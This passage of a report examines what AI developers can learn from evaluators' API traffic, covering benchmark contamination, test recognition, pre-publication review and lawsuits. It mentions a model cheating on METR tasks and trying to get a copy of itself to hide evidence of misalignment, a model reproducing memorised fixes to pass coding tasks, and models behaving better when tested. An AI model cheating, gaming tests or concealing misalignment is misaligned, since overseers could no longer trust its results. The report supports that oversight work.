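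The dispute has little direct bearing on the university team, because a developer that holds the logs doesn't need to trick its own software, and Anthropic's pilot used no API data. An intermediate result is more relevant. The small Claude model was told to remove identifying details, but its summaries still named the disease in 49 of 100 chats. A disease is arguably part of the topic rather than an identifying detail. This is a problem for researchers because a summary can omit every name and still state their hypothesis.

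Annamalai and colleagues describe systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google that are comparable to Anthropic's. Each system strips out personal details and then summarises or labels the chats. The researchers did not test their attack on these systems.

### Tracing accounts to people

Anthropic has also shown that it can identify the owners of accounts that hide who runs them. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 23 February 2026) accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed them to the laboratories by comparing network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, sometimes with confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity.

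Anthropic says that request metadata let it trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers there, and that the metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic named the laboratories but not the people, and it didn't publish the metadata, so outsiders can't check either claim.

The MiniMax case is the closest parallel to predicting a paper from research traffic. Anthropic matched the timing of the requests to the company's public product plans, and it detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, it could see MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

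The rivals in Anthropic's report were easier to trace than the university team in some ways, because they sent far more requests. MiniMax sent over 13 million, and even DeepSeek's 150,000 were almost 19 times the team's 8,000. But the team uses its own name, which makes it easier to trace, and its requests share some of the signs that Anthropic looks for, such as repetitive prompts on a narrow subject. If the team used Claude to grade replies against a scoring guide, it would also resemble DeepSeek, which sent requests of that kind. But Anthropic's report is about rivals that it says broke its terms, and tracing them is not evidence that the company looks for its critics.

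### How sure a developer could be

Suppose a developer searches its records for a pattern typical of critical studies, such as many repeats of paired prompts about one kind of failure. Assume that 2% of accounts are preparing a critical study, and that the pattern appears in 60% of those accounts and 0.5% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what determines the chance that an account with the pattern is preparing a critical study.

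Of 10,000 accounts, 200 are preparing a critical study, and 120 of these show the pattern. Among the other 9,800 accounts, 49 show it. The developer therefore finds 169 accounts, and 120 of them, or 71%, are preparing a critical study. As a formula:

P(study | pattern) = (0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.005) ≈ 0.71

Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Change | Probability of a critical study |
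|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Pattern appears in 30% of critical studies | 55% |
| Pattern appears in every critical study | 80% |
| 0.2% of accounts are preparing a critical study | 19% |
| Pattern appears in 5% of other accounts | 20% |

The assumption about other accounts matters most. A tenfold error in the 2% would distort the result about as much, but the developer can correct for that by choosing which accounts to search. Across all of a developer's customers, 2% is surely too high, since a million accounts would then include 20,000 critical studies. It is more plausible for accounts at universities or those with research credits, but many of these also send repeated prompts on a schedule for reasons unrelated to criticism, which makes the 0.5% less plausible for them.

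A developer that can see the content, unlike one with only metadata, can improve on the 71%. Employees with permission could read a few prompts from each of the 169 accounts and be nearly certain about most of them.

### Benchmark runs, split studies and unread logs

Routine benchmark runs are the main source of false alarms. Companies send standard test questions to several models before choosing one, and the metadata can look just like that of a critical study. The developer can usually tell the two apart by comparing the prompts with published question sets, and it may also recognise the testing software. In the Imperial College audit, the specialists linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the group's description kept some of the tool's distinctive wording. But a team that writes a damning paper using only a public benchmark would look like any other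 customer, even to someone reading its prompts.

Each developer can still learn much about a study that is spread over several of them. If the team compares four companies' models on all 400 prompts, each company receives the whole test set and its own model's results, but not the other models' results. Giving each company 100 different prompts would hide three quarters of the test set from each, but it would undermine the comparison, and 100 prompts are more than enough to reveal the hypothesis. The companies could also share what they see. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other AI laboratories and cloud providers, though that is very different from exchanging information about safety researchers. Spreading the work over many accounts with one developer could make it more conspicuous, since synchronised timing and shared payment methods were among the signs that linked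 DeepSeek's accounts.

A developer may also keep the logs and never search them, in which case it learns nothing from them about the study. Until it deletes them, though, a rumour about the paper could prompt a search at any time, and the team wouldn't know. The team also can't easily confirm that there are no logs. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify a promise of zero data retention, which leaves the evaluator trusting the developer's word.

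## When the developer sees private test questions

By day 21 the university team has sent the developer all 400 prompts in its private test set. If the developer trained its next model on those prompts, the new model might report the bugs in those examples but still hide bugs in other programs. Anyone who reran the test would then overestimate the model's honesty.

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers enter a model's training, which makes its score misleading. Researchers' own queries can't contaminate their first test run unless the developer updates the model partway through, because training ended before the questions arrived. The harm comes when researchers reuse the questions on a later model, as they must to compare one year's models with the next.

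### Training on the questions

If a model can solve a share p of a test's tasks and has memorised the answers to a share c, it scores c + (1 − c)p. On a 120-task test, a model that can solve half the tasks and has memorised 12 answers scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%, instead of 50%. Chance typically moves such a score by about 4.6 points (the standard error, √(0.5 × 0.5 / 120)), so an outsider couldn't tell this gain from luck.

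Most known contamination comes from published material. The software-security company Endor Labs reported in *Claude Fable 5 Mythos Grade Hype* that Fable 5 cheated on 38 of 200 coding tasks, almost always by reproducing fixes it had memorised from its training data. The fixes came from the software projects themselves, so Anthropic did not need to see anyone's test traffic to train on them.

### Tuning towards the test

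A developer that knows the topic or the scoring method can also raise its score without copying any questions. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a classifier that an evaluator judges only by its true positive rate, the share of real cases it catches. The owner can raise that rate by making the classifier flag more of everything, but this also causes more false alarms. In the university team's study, a developer that knew the team was counting replies that mention a bug could train its model to end every reply with "there may be bugs in this code", which would improve the score but tell users nothing.

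One recent argument about tuning concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules a model must work out by playing. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, against a previous record of 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public and so could have trained it on similar puzzles. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 beat the previous Opus model by much less on those games. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

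Greg Kamradt, who helped build ARC-AGI-3, replied that one weak game could be an isolated lapse, and that the older model had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that the gains on Witness were broad, though still far smaller. His results are consistent with tuning towards a known format, but they can't show what Anthropic trained on, and Anthropic could have learned this format from the published games. Research traffic matters more when the evaluator has published nothing, because the developer has no other way to learn what the test looks like.

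Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that a model trained on plenty of public tasks can overfit to private ones if the two sets are too alike. They sent puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as grids of numbers, without mentioning the test's name or its colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the test's colour code. They believe that this kind of overfitting is now happening, "accidentally or intentionally, although we cannot determine which". The colour code appears in the test's public materials, so its use is not evidence that private tasks had leaked. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* also describes laboratories tuning their systems to the test's logic. It cites an analysis by Poetiq, a company that builds on other firms' models, in which many models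 did much worse on tasks outside the public set.

### Recognising the test

A developer that recognizes a test when it arrives could give it special treatment. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software detected the official emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that Volkswagen could not have written this software if it had known less about the test procedure. Similarly, a developer that had logged the team's prompts could send them to a more careful model than its customers get.

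The comparison fits badly in one respect, which they acknowledge. Volkswagen needed software to detect the test because the car was in someone else's hands. An AI developer usually knows about the test already and runs the system throughout, so it could switch models by hand. Another difference is that Volkswagen wrote its software on purpose, while a model might learn from its training data what tests look like and behave better during them without anyone planning it.

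Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring its cars on ordinary roads. An evaluator can do something similar by sending a few of its prompts from an account with no link to the study, but this works only if the developer recognises tests by the account rather than by their wording.

Developers sometimes change which model answers a test, though the best-documented case was a safety measure that Anthropic applied openly to every customer. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its classifiers either refused prompts that touched on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The newsletter The Batch reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that Anthropic's Claude Code tool recorded the switch in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had answered. On a set of graduate-level science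 questions, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the prompts it was passed, and at 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

### ARC Prize and its semi-private set

The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024 to run the ARC-AGI tests. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule. The test measures whether a model can handle something new, so the score is worthless if the model has already seen the tasks.

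ARC Prize publishes some tasks for anyone to use and divides the rest into two sets, according to its *Official Testing Policy*. It calls one set "Semi-Private" because it uses that set to score commercial models, which means sending the tasks to the developers' servers, where some may leak over time. It restricts the other set, called private, to a few trusted parties and uses it to rank entries in its own competition. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks in each set, and Chollet and colleagues describe the private ones as "theoretically free from leakage".

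To keep that protection, ARC Prize can't use the private set on models it can reach only through their developers, which include the most capable ones. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. In the same period, ARC Prize verified a score of 54% on the benchmark for a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but it tested that system through an outside API. Bucknall and colleagues cite the risk of exposure as the reason ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 model only on the semi-private set.

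To limit the leakage, ARC Prize requires a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement from every provider it tests and turns off web search, which could expose a task on the open web. If it finds that someone has targeted its test sets, it can remove the results and ban the offender permanently. It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year, so that older tasks matter less as more developers receive them.

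Its other safeguard is to compare scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a model that has also been trained on the semi-private ones should show a smaller gap between the two scores. This works less well as models improve. In ARC Prize's *Results*, as of 22 November 2026, several models had 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Their public scores could be at most 1.5 points higher, whether or not any tasks had leaked. Replacing the tasks is a stronger defence, but new tasks don't stay hard for long either. ARC-AGI-3 came out in 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 100% on it by mid-November.

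### The decision on Claude Fable 5

When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, Anthropic's Covered Models rule did not allow zero data retention for it. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize did not want to expose its private questions to the 30-day retention requirement, and said it would post results if it could test the model without handing the questions over.

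ARC Prize's refusal was reasonable. It has no way to check what happens to a stored copy of a task, and it can't take back a task that has leaked. If it had made an exception for Anthropic, other developers could have asked for the same. The chance of harm from this one run may have been small, since Anthropic's stated purpose was to detect misuse and a copy kept in a log for 30 days doesn't contaminate the test unless someone uses it. As a result of the refusal, the public had no verified ARC score for a leading model at its launch.

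ARC Prize did eventually test the model. Its November results list Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score for ARC-AGI-3. The entry is dated 9 June, which is the model's release date and can't be the test date. ARC Prize does not state there which data terms applied. Anthropic had relaxed its rule by early September and offered some customers temporary ZDR, so the simplest explanation is that ARC Prize tested under such an exemption, but it could also have negotiated its own.

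The missing ARC-AGI-3 score is weak evidence about the terms, because several models from other companies lack one too. In July The Decoder also cited an ARC Prize figure of around 20% on ARC-AGI-3 for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models, although the table has no such score. The dispute concerned only the Fable terms. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on its semi-private tasks in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and by November it had scored Fable 5.2 on all three versions of ARC-AGI.

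Few evaluators are known to have followed ARC Prize. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* refers to "some evaluators" who withheld proprietary prompts over the retention terms, but names only ARC Prize. Artificial Analysis, which compares commercial models, tested Fable 5 before its launch. Vals AI, which has proprietary benchmarks, and the team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, also tested it.

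### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, also tested Fable 5 on FrontierMath, a collection of original and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. FrontierMath had caused an earlier dispute over what a developer could see.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, when no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, responded to the criticism on the forum LessWrong, writing that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions and that a contract had kept Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch. OpenAI had promised verbally, but not in writing, that it would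 not train on the material.

Epoch then published a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and Epoch was preparing a held-out set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch also conceded that it should have pressed harder for the right to tell its contributors. Later in 2025 it added Tier 4, the hardest group of problems. It shared 28 of these with OpenAI, along with their solutions, and withheld 20 entirely. Epoch has since issued a second version of Tier 4, so those counts may have changed.

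A held-out set lets Epoch compare a model's score on problems that OpenAI has with its score on problems that OpenAI doesn't have. The two groups contain 28 and 20 problems, so if a model solves half of each, the difference between its scores has a standard error of about 15 points. The gap would have to be close to 30 points to be good evidence of contamination.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said at the time that he believed OpenAI's result was honest but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, since the public model was a different version that used less computing power, and Epoch used a different set of problems. But OpenAI had the opportunity to contaminate the test, and the public had only an unwritten promise that it wouldn't.

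A developer can fund a benchmark without getting access to its private questions. In November 2025 ARC Prize announced donations from five AI laboratories, but its policy gives sponsors no privileged access to its unpublished tasks.

Withholding problems from OpenAI also doesn't hide them from the developers whose models Epoch tests. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Fable 5 solved 88% of Tier 4. To test a hosted model, Epoch has to send the questions to the developer, which makes them semi-private in ARC Prize's sense. Epoch can withhold the correct answers, but a developer whose model gets 88% right already has most of those answers.

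### Whether developers train on evaluators' prompts

There appears to be no public case of a developer deliberately training on test questions taken from evaluators' API traffic. The best-known attempt to measure exposure is *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 255 papers that had used OpenAI's models. It estimated that, in the first year, researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test samples from 263 benchmarks. It counted data as leaked if researchers had sent it under terms that let OpenAI train on it, chiefly through the ChatGPT website. It did not establish how much of that data OpenAI used.

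Developers say they exclude API data from training by default, as OpenAI has done since March 2023. This is somewhat reassuring, because banks and hospitals rely on the same promise, and a developer that broke it to gain a few points on a benchmark would risk far more than it gained. But the promise covers only default settings, so it doesn't protect a team that has agreed to share its logs. It also doesn't prevent an employee who has read the questions from commissioning similar ones and tuning the model on those, without using the original prompts as training data.

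Developers also report some contamination in the system cards they publish with new models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* credits Anthropic with disclosing more about contamination than OpenAI and Google did in the cards it reviewed. Such disclosures depend on the developer looking for the test questions in its own training data, which outsiders can't search.

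The university team could check for contamination itself by writing 800 prompts, sending 400 in the study and keeping the other 400 on its own machines until the developer releases its next model. If that model does much better on the 400 it may have been trained on, contamination is a likely cause. If the model would pass 75% of either set without contamination, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so the team could reliably detect contamination only if the model had memorised about a quarter of the first set. The check also works only once, because running it sends the second 400 prompts to the developer too.

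## Early warning of unpublished findings

The university team's 8,000 requests contain the evidence for its finding as well as its test questions. The model names the bug 15 percentage points less often when users ask whether the program is ready than when they ask for its faults. The team won't publish this until day 91. If the developer works it out from the traffic before then, it has early warning, meaning it learned of an unpublished finding from research traffic rather than from the researchers.

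### Notice, review and early warning

Researchers often tell a company about a flaw before they publish it. In coordinated disclosure, a long-standing custom in software security, they report the flaw privately and give the company a fixed period to repair it before they publish. The researchers decide what to send and when. If the university team wrote to the developer on day 61, the developer would have 30 days for repairs, and the team would know this. With early warning, the developer could start work on day 22 without the team's knowledge.

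A contract can also entitle the developer to read a report before the public does. METR accepted such terms when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw chain of thought. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and it disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication.

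According to METR, it and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI's review would check only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR says the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

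Some of METR's main conclusions depended on what OpenAI had told it. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. For Sol it got 11.3 hours when it counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When it discarded the cheating attempts, it got 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It was also somewhat reassured about OpenAI's ability to catch a dangerously misaligned model by incidents that OpenAI had reported. If METR had drawn alarming conclusions from the same material, OpenAI could have stopped it from publishing them for as long as the material was secret.

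OpenAI approved some unflattering findings. METR reported that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It also reported that, in the incidents OpenAI disclosed, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. This suggests that OpenAI kept to the informal understanding. But readers usually can't check this because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, public information about assessments rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

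Other evaluators have different terms. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 also require its approval. Apollo Research's later terms rule out redactions made merely because a finding is unflattering, which puts in writing part of what METR had only as an understanding. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions, and having auditors work under standardised terms.

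METR knew that OpenAI would see its conclusions, and it could tell its readers so. The university team uses the public API and has not agreed to any such review, so it has nothing to disclose. It could suspect that the developer had early warning of its findings only if the developer did something that suggested it.

### What a developer could do before day 91

Users would benefit most if the developer fixed the model. Its engineers could train the model to report every bug it finds, no matter who asks, and programmers would have the fixed version up to 70 days before the paper appeared. The team's result would be less timely, but the public would lose nothing if the developer also disclosed what it had changed.

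Without that disclosure, the same repair could discredit the paper. A journalist might rerun the 400 prompts once each on day 95. If the model hasn't changed, the journalist should find a gap of about 15 points between the two kinds of user, with a standard error of about 3.7 points, so even this small test would usually reproduce the result. If the gap has disappeared, the journalist can't tell whether the developer fixed the fault, the developer trained the model to pass these particular prompts, or the research team made a mistake and the fault never existed.

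Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. Evaluators could then state exactly which version they had tested, and readers could see whether the public was using the same one. Bucknall and colleagues add that developers may have commercial reasons to obscure the version, and that cryptographic proof that the versions match is a longer-term prospect. Until then, evaluators can record the identifier but must trust the developer to have applied it honestly.

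The developer could also prepare a rebuttal, which may help or mislead the public. If some of the "bugs" in the team's programs were harmless, a developer that had checked them could point this out on day 91, before newspapers repeated the error. But it could also respond with figures from its own records that nobody outside the company can verify. The team would have had no chance to examine this response beforehand, whereas the developer would have had the team's data for weeks.

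The developer might publish first, adding a paragraph to its next system card saying that the model sometimes fails to mention bugs when a user seems ready to release a program. Readers would learn of the flaw sooner, but in the developer's words and with numbers it chose. The team would then appear to be confirming something the developer had already admitted, and a doctoral student could lose a publication as a result.

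A developer could stop the study during the run by suspending the account. If it did so at the end of day 10, the team would have about 3,800 replies. These would cover 190 of its 400 prompts if it was finishing all 20 repeats of each prompt before moving on. Suspension protects the public when someone is misusing the model, and a developer may honestly mistake a red-teamer for a misuser. Suspending the account because the developer dislikes the finding benefits only the developer.

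### X Corp. v. Media Matters

The social media company X, formerly Twitter, provides the clearest example of a company using its records against a critic. On 16 November 2023 Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors conservative media, reported that X had placed advertisements for Apple, IBM, Oracle and other brands next to pro-Nazi posts. Four days later X sued the organisation and the article's author, Eric Hananoki, in Texas.

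In X Corp.'s *Complaint* (2023), the company's lawyers used what they called internal user data to reconstruct Media Matters' reporting method. They alleged that Media Matters used an account more than 30 days old because X filters out advertisements for newer ones. They said the account followed only 30 others, all fringe figures or large brands, compared with 219 for a typical active user. They also alleged that Media Matters scrolled and refreshed the account's feed to generate 13 to 15 times as many advertisements per hour as a typical user would see.

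X also checked which other accounts had seen the results. According to the complaint, no other account saw advertisements from IBM, Comcast or Oracle next to the posts in question, and only two accounts saw Apple's. X calculated that the pairings in the article made up 0.0000009090909% of that day's impressions, or about one in 110 million. Media Matters had set its account to private, which hid whom it followed from readers but not from X.

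These are allegations, and Media Matters disputes X's account of its motives. Media Matters' *Complaint* (2025), filed in California, calls X's lawsuits punishment for truthful reporting. X does not deny that the advertisements appeared beside the posts, but alleges that Media Matters forced the pairings and then presented them as typical. If X's figures are right, readers of the article would want to know that the reporter had refreshed an unusual feed until the pairings appeared. An AI developer could make a similar complaint about researchers who sent a prompt thousands of times and printed only the worst reply.

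X apparently examined the account after the article came out, so the case doesn't show early warning. It does show how quickly a company can use its own records to reconstruct a critic's method in detail. X used its data in a filing four days after the article. A critic can't examine the company's records as easily, and Media Matters was still asking the court for X's records 32 months later.

The Texas court had set a jury trial for 23 February 2026, according to the docket on PacerMonitor, but the parties were still arguing over evidence that summer. In September 2025, Judge Reed O'Connor again refused to transfer the case to California (Koenig, 2025, *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit*). In April 2026, the court also ordered Media Matters to hand over information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*).

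The latest reported ruling, of 23 July 2026, went partly the other way. Courthouse News' *X ordered to turn over deleted posts in defamation case* describes Media Matters' request for deleted posts from about 15 users whose content its articles had discussed. O'Connor ordered X to produce the posts X had deleted, but not those users had deleted themselves. JNS's *Judge orders X to share deleted antisemitic posts with Media Matters* adds that X had to produce related internal communications by 31 August. Media Matters hopes to show that X knew, or should have known, what these accounts were posting.

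X has also sued Media Matters abroad. Media Matters argued that under X's own terms of service the dispute belonged in California, and a California court ordered X to stop pursuing its Irish case. According to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025), an appeals court overturned that order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to object. Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars on its defence.

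### Prompts in the copyright lawsuits

OpenAI has also objected to how an opponent used its model. On 27 December 2023 the New York Times sued it for copyright infringement, in the case that later led to the 2025 preservation order, and attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles. In a motion to dismiss parts of the suit, filed on 26 February 2024, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack" its products. It said the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts, had used deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use, and had fed the model parts of the articles it wanted reproduced. The newspaper's lawyer replied that the Times had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying.

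The Times had published the prompts that worked but not the ones that failed, so OpenAI either took the number of attempts from its own records or estimated it. If it used its records, this is the closest known parallel to the university team's position, because a developer would have used its traffic data to challenge the method behind a damaging result. Like X, OpenAI made the argument only after its critic had gone public.

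In its motion, OpenAI also attributed the copying to a bug it had committed to fixing. A fix would help other publishers whose articles the model might copy, but it would also make the newspaper's examples harder to reproduce, the same difficulty the journalist would face on day 95.

Despite that traffic, OpenAI seems to have had no early warning of the New York Times' suit. In a public statement on 8 January 2024, OpenAI said that the newspaper had refused to share its examples during their negotiations, and that OpenAI learned of the suit by reading the Times. OpenAI had reason to present itself as surprised. But if the statement is accurate, a customer with a known grievance ran a very large test on OpenAI's models, and nobody at the company connected the traffic with the dispute.

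Prompts were also at issue in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, which a group of novelists brought in 2023. Their lawyers had asked ChatGPT about the novels and attached its summaries to the complaint. OpenAI also wanted the lawyers' other tests, including those that hadn't supported the claim, and in June 2024 a magistrate judge ordered the novelists to hand them over. In August the district judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, reversed most of that order. She held that the prompts were opinion work product, which US courts rarely make anyone disclose, because they reflected the lawyers' thinking about how to question ChatGPT. The novelists had to give OpenAI only the prompts and account settings behind the examples in their complaint.

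OpenAI had to ask for the tests, although they had presumably run on its own servers. It may not have known which accounts the lawyers used, or it may have thought it improper to search for them. The ruling decided what the novelists had to hand over and didn't address records that OpenAI might already hold. It would also do little to protect the university team, because work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation, not for a scientific paper.

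A developer's data terms can weaken a user's claim to confidentiality. In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude were neither privileged nor work product. Rakoff's reasons included that the defendant had used Claude without instructions from his lawyers and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to others.

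### The case for letting developers see the work

A developer that can see an evaluator's work may be able to improve it. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes an audit by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, such as acquiring resources or copying themselves. After reading the final report, Anthropic realised it could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about ARC's method. Getting a model to perform near its limits takes skill in prompting and fine-tuning, and Anthropic argued that most people with this skill work at AI companies.

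The same post gives another example, from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many companies' models. Anthropic trained its early models to expect conversations in a particular format. HELM didn't use that format because it prompted every company's model in the same way, and Anthropic said this made its model's results misleading. If the university team unknowingly made a similar mistake and the developer noticed it in the traffic, a message on day 5 would save the team from publishing a false result.

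Anthropic's own researchers once measured social bias in some models and found none. A colleague who had helped create the test asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and they weren't. The colleague could help because the researchers had chosen to share their results internally. This is a reason to ask experts to check a study, but researchers can do that without letting the developer read everything they send.

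Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but argue that developers could provide most of that benefit by giving evaluators deeper access to the model and more information about it. Evaluators might then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues think their independence could be worth the lost time. In HELM's case, Anthropic could publish the format its models expect, and any evaluator could use it without revealing any prompts.

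They also consider the argument that the public should be able to see what evaluators do, so that careless evaluators can't pass off poor work as independent scrutiny. They find it compelling, but suggest that an official body could accredit good evaluators instead. They also suggest allowing more secrecy for tests that involve national security than for other tests.

The argument about speed is strongest for dangerous findings. If a team discovers a prompt that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer should know that day, and few people would object if it learned this from its logs. Coordinated disclosure is nearly as fast when researchers are willing to use it, so early warning adds most when they are slow or careless, or don't realise what they have found. The university team's finding is less urgent, and the developer would gain a few weeks to repair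 a fault that the team could have reported on day 22.

### What is documented

None of these lawsuits involves a developer using API logs to pre-empt a safety paper, and Bucknall and colleagues, who argue that evaluators need privacy from developers, cite no such case. Hosted access still makes early warning possible. The court papers do show that companies dispute their critics' methods once the criticism is public, sometimes using internal records.

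There is also some evidence that developers overlook useful information in their records. OpenAI said the Times' suit surprised it. Anthropic did not know enough about ARC's method to offer an opinion until it read the final report. If ARC worked through Anthropic's servers, as outside evaluators usually do with a company's models, Anthropic could have found much of that method in its records earlier. But these examples date from 2023, a year before Anthropic described Clio, and searching such records is now much easier.

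The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because outsiders would find one very hard to recognise. Developers change their models so often that a change before publication proves little. Anthropic, for example, added Fable versions to its list of Covered Models on 9 June, 31 August and 9 November 2026. A team that finished its requests on a random day between the first and last of those dates had about a 90% chance of seeing a new version within 70 days, whether or not anyone at Anthropic had looked at its work.

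The team could send a small sample of its prompts every week and note when the answers changed. It could also deposit a sealed copy of its results with a third party on day 21, to prove it had them before any announcement by the developer. These steps would show what the team knew and when the model changed, but not why it changed. The best evidence would be a record of who opened the team's requests. Anthropic has such a log for Covered Models, but it keeps the log itself.

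## Whether being watched deters critical research

Being watched could affect the university team's study even if the developer never acted on what it saw. If the team expected trouble, it might not send the 8,000 requests, or it might test the model's spelling instead of its honesty. This would be a chilling effect, in which researchers drop, soften or move lawful work because they fear the consequences of being observed.

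The argument that hosted access deters critical research assumes that researchers believe the developer can see their work and expect to be harmed as a result, for example by losing their accounts. It also assumes that the expected harm is large enough to change what they study or publish, and that the lost work would have been worth having. If any of these assumptions is false, the argument fails, even if the developer reads every prompt.

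### What researchers believe about the logs

Anyone who reads the developers' terms has good reason to believe that a company can see research traffic, but nobody appears to have asked a broad sample of researchers whether they have read those terms. Researchers who know only that a developer doesn't train on API data may assume that it doesn't store the data either, in which case its logs can't deter them.

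ARC Prize read the terms and declined to test Claude Fable 5 at launch, giving the records Anthropic would keep as its reason. This is the best-documented case in AI research of an evaluator being deterred from a lawful test. But ARC Prize was worried that its questions would leak, not that Anthropic would punish it, and it lost nothing by saying so. Cases where researchers fear reprisals are harder to find because those researchers have a reason to keep quiet.

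### Warnings and closed accounts

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Users could see only a summary of the reasoning, written by a second model, and some tried to extract the original. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* (Strawberry was the model's code name), users then reported emails from OpenAI saying that it had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and that they could lose access to the model after further violations. Some users blamed the warnings on the phrase "reasoning trace", and others on the word "reasoning" alone. 80 Level, a website about game development, reported that Mozilla's Marco Figueroa received a warning.

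The emails are direct evidence that OpenAI was checking prompts and acting against the accounts behind them. They don't show that it closed any account, and users' guesses about trigger words are unreliable. OpenAI said it hid the reasoning so that it could monitor the model's unfiltered thoughts, and admitted that secrecy also gave it a competitive advantage. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched on 25 March 2026, accepts reports of replies that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, so a finding that users were warned not to pursue in 2024 might now earn a reward. The programme excludes jailbreaks in general, though OpenAI periodically runs private bounties for particular harms, such as biological risks.

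Reid Southen, a concept artist who has worked on major films, found that the latest version of Midjourney's image generator produced an image very close to a still from *Joker*. He repeated the result with other films and posted examples on X. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Midjourney revoked Southen's access and wiped his history the same day, which Marcus called retaliation.

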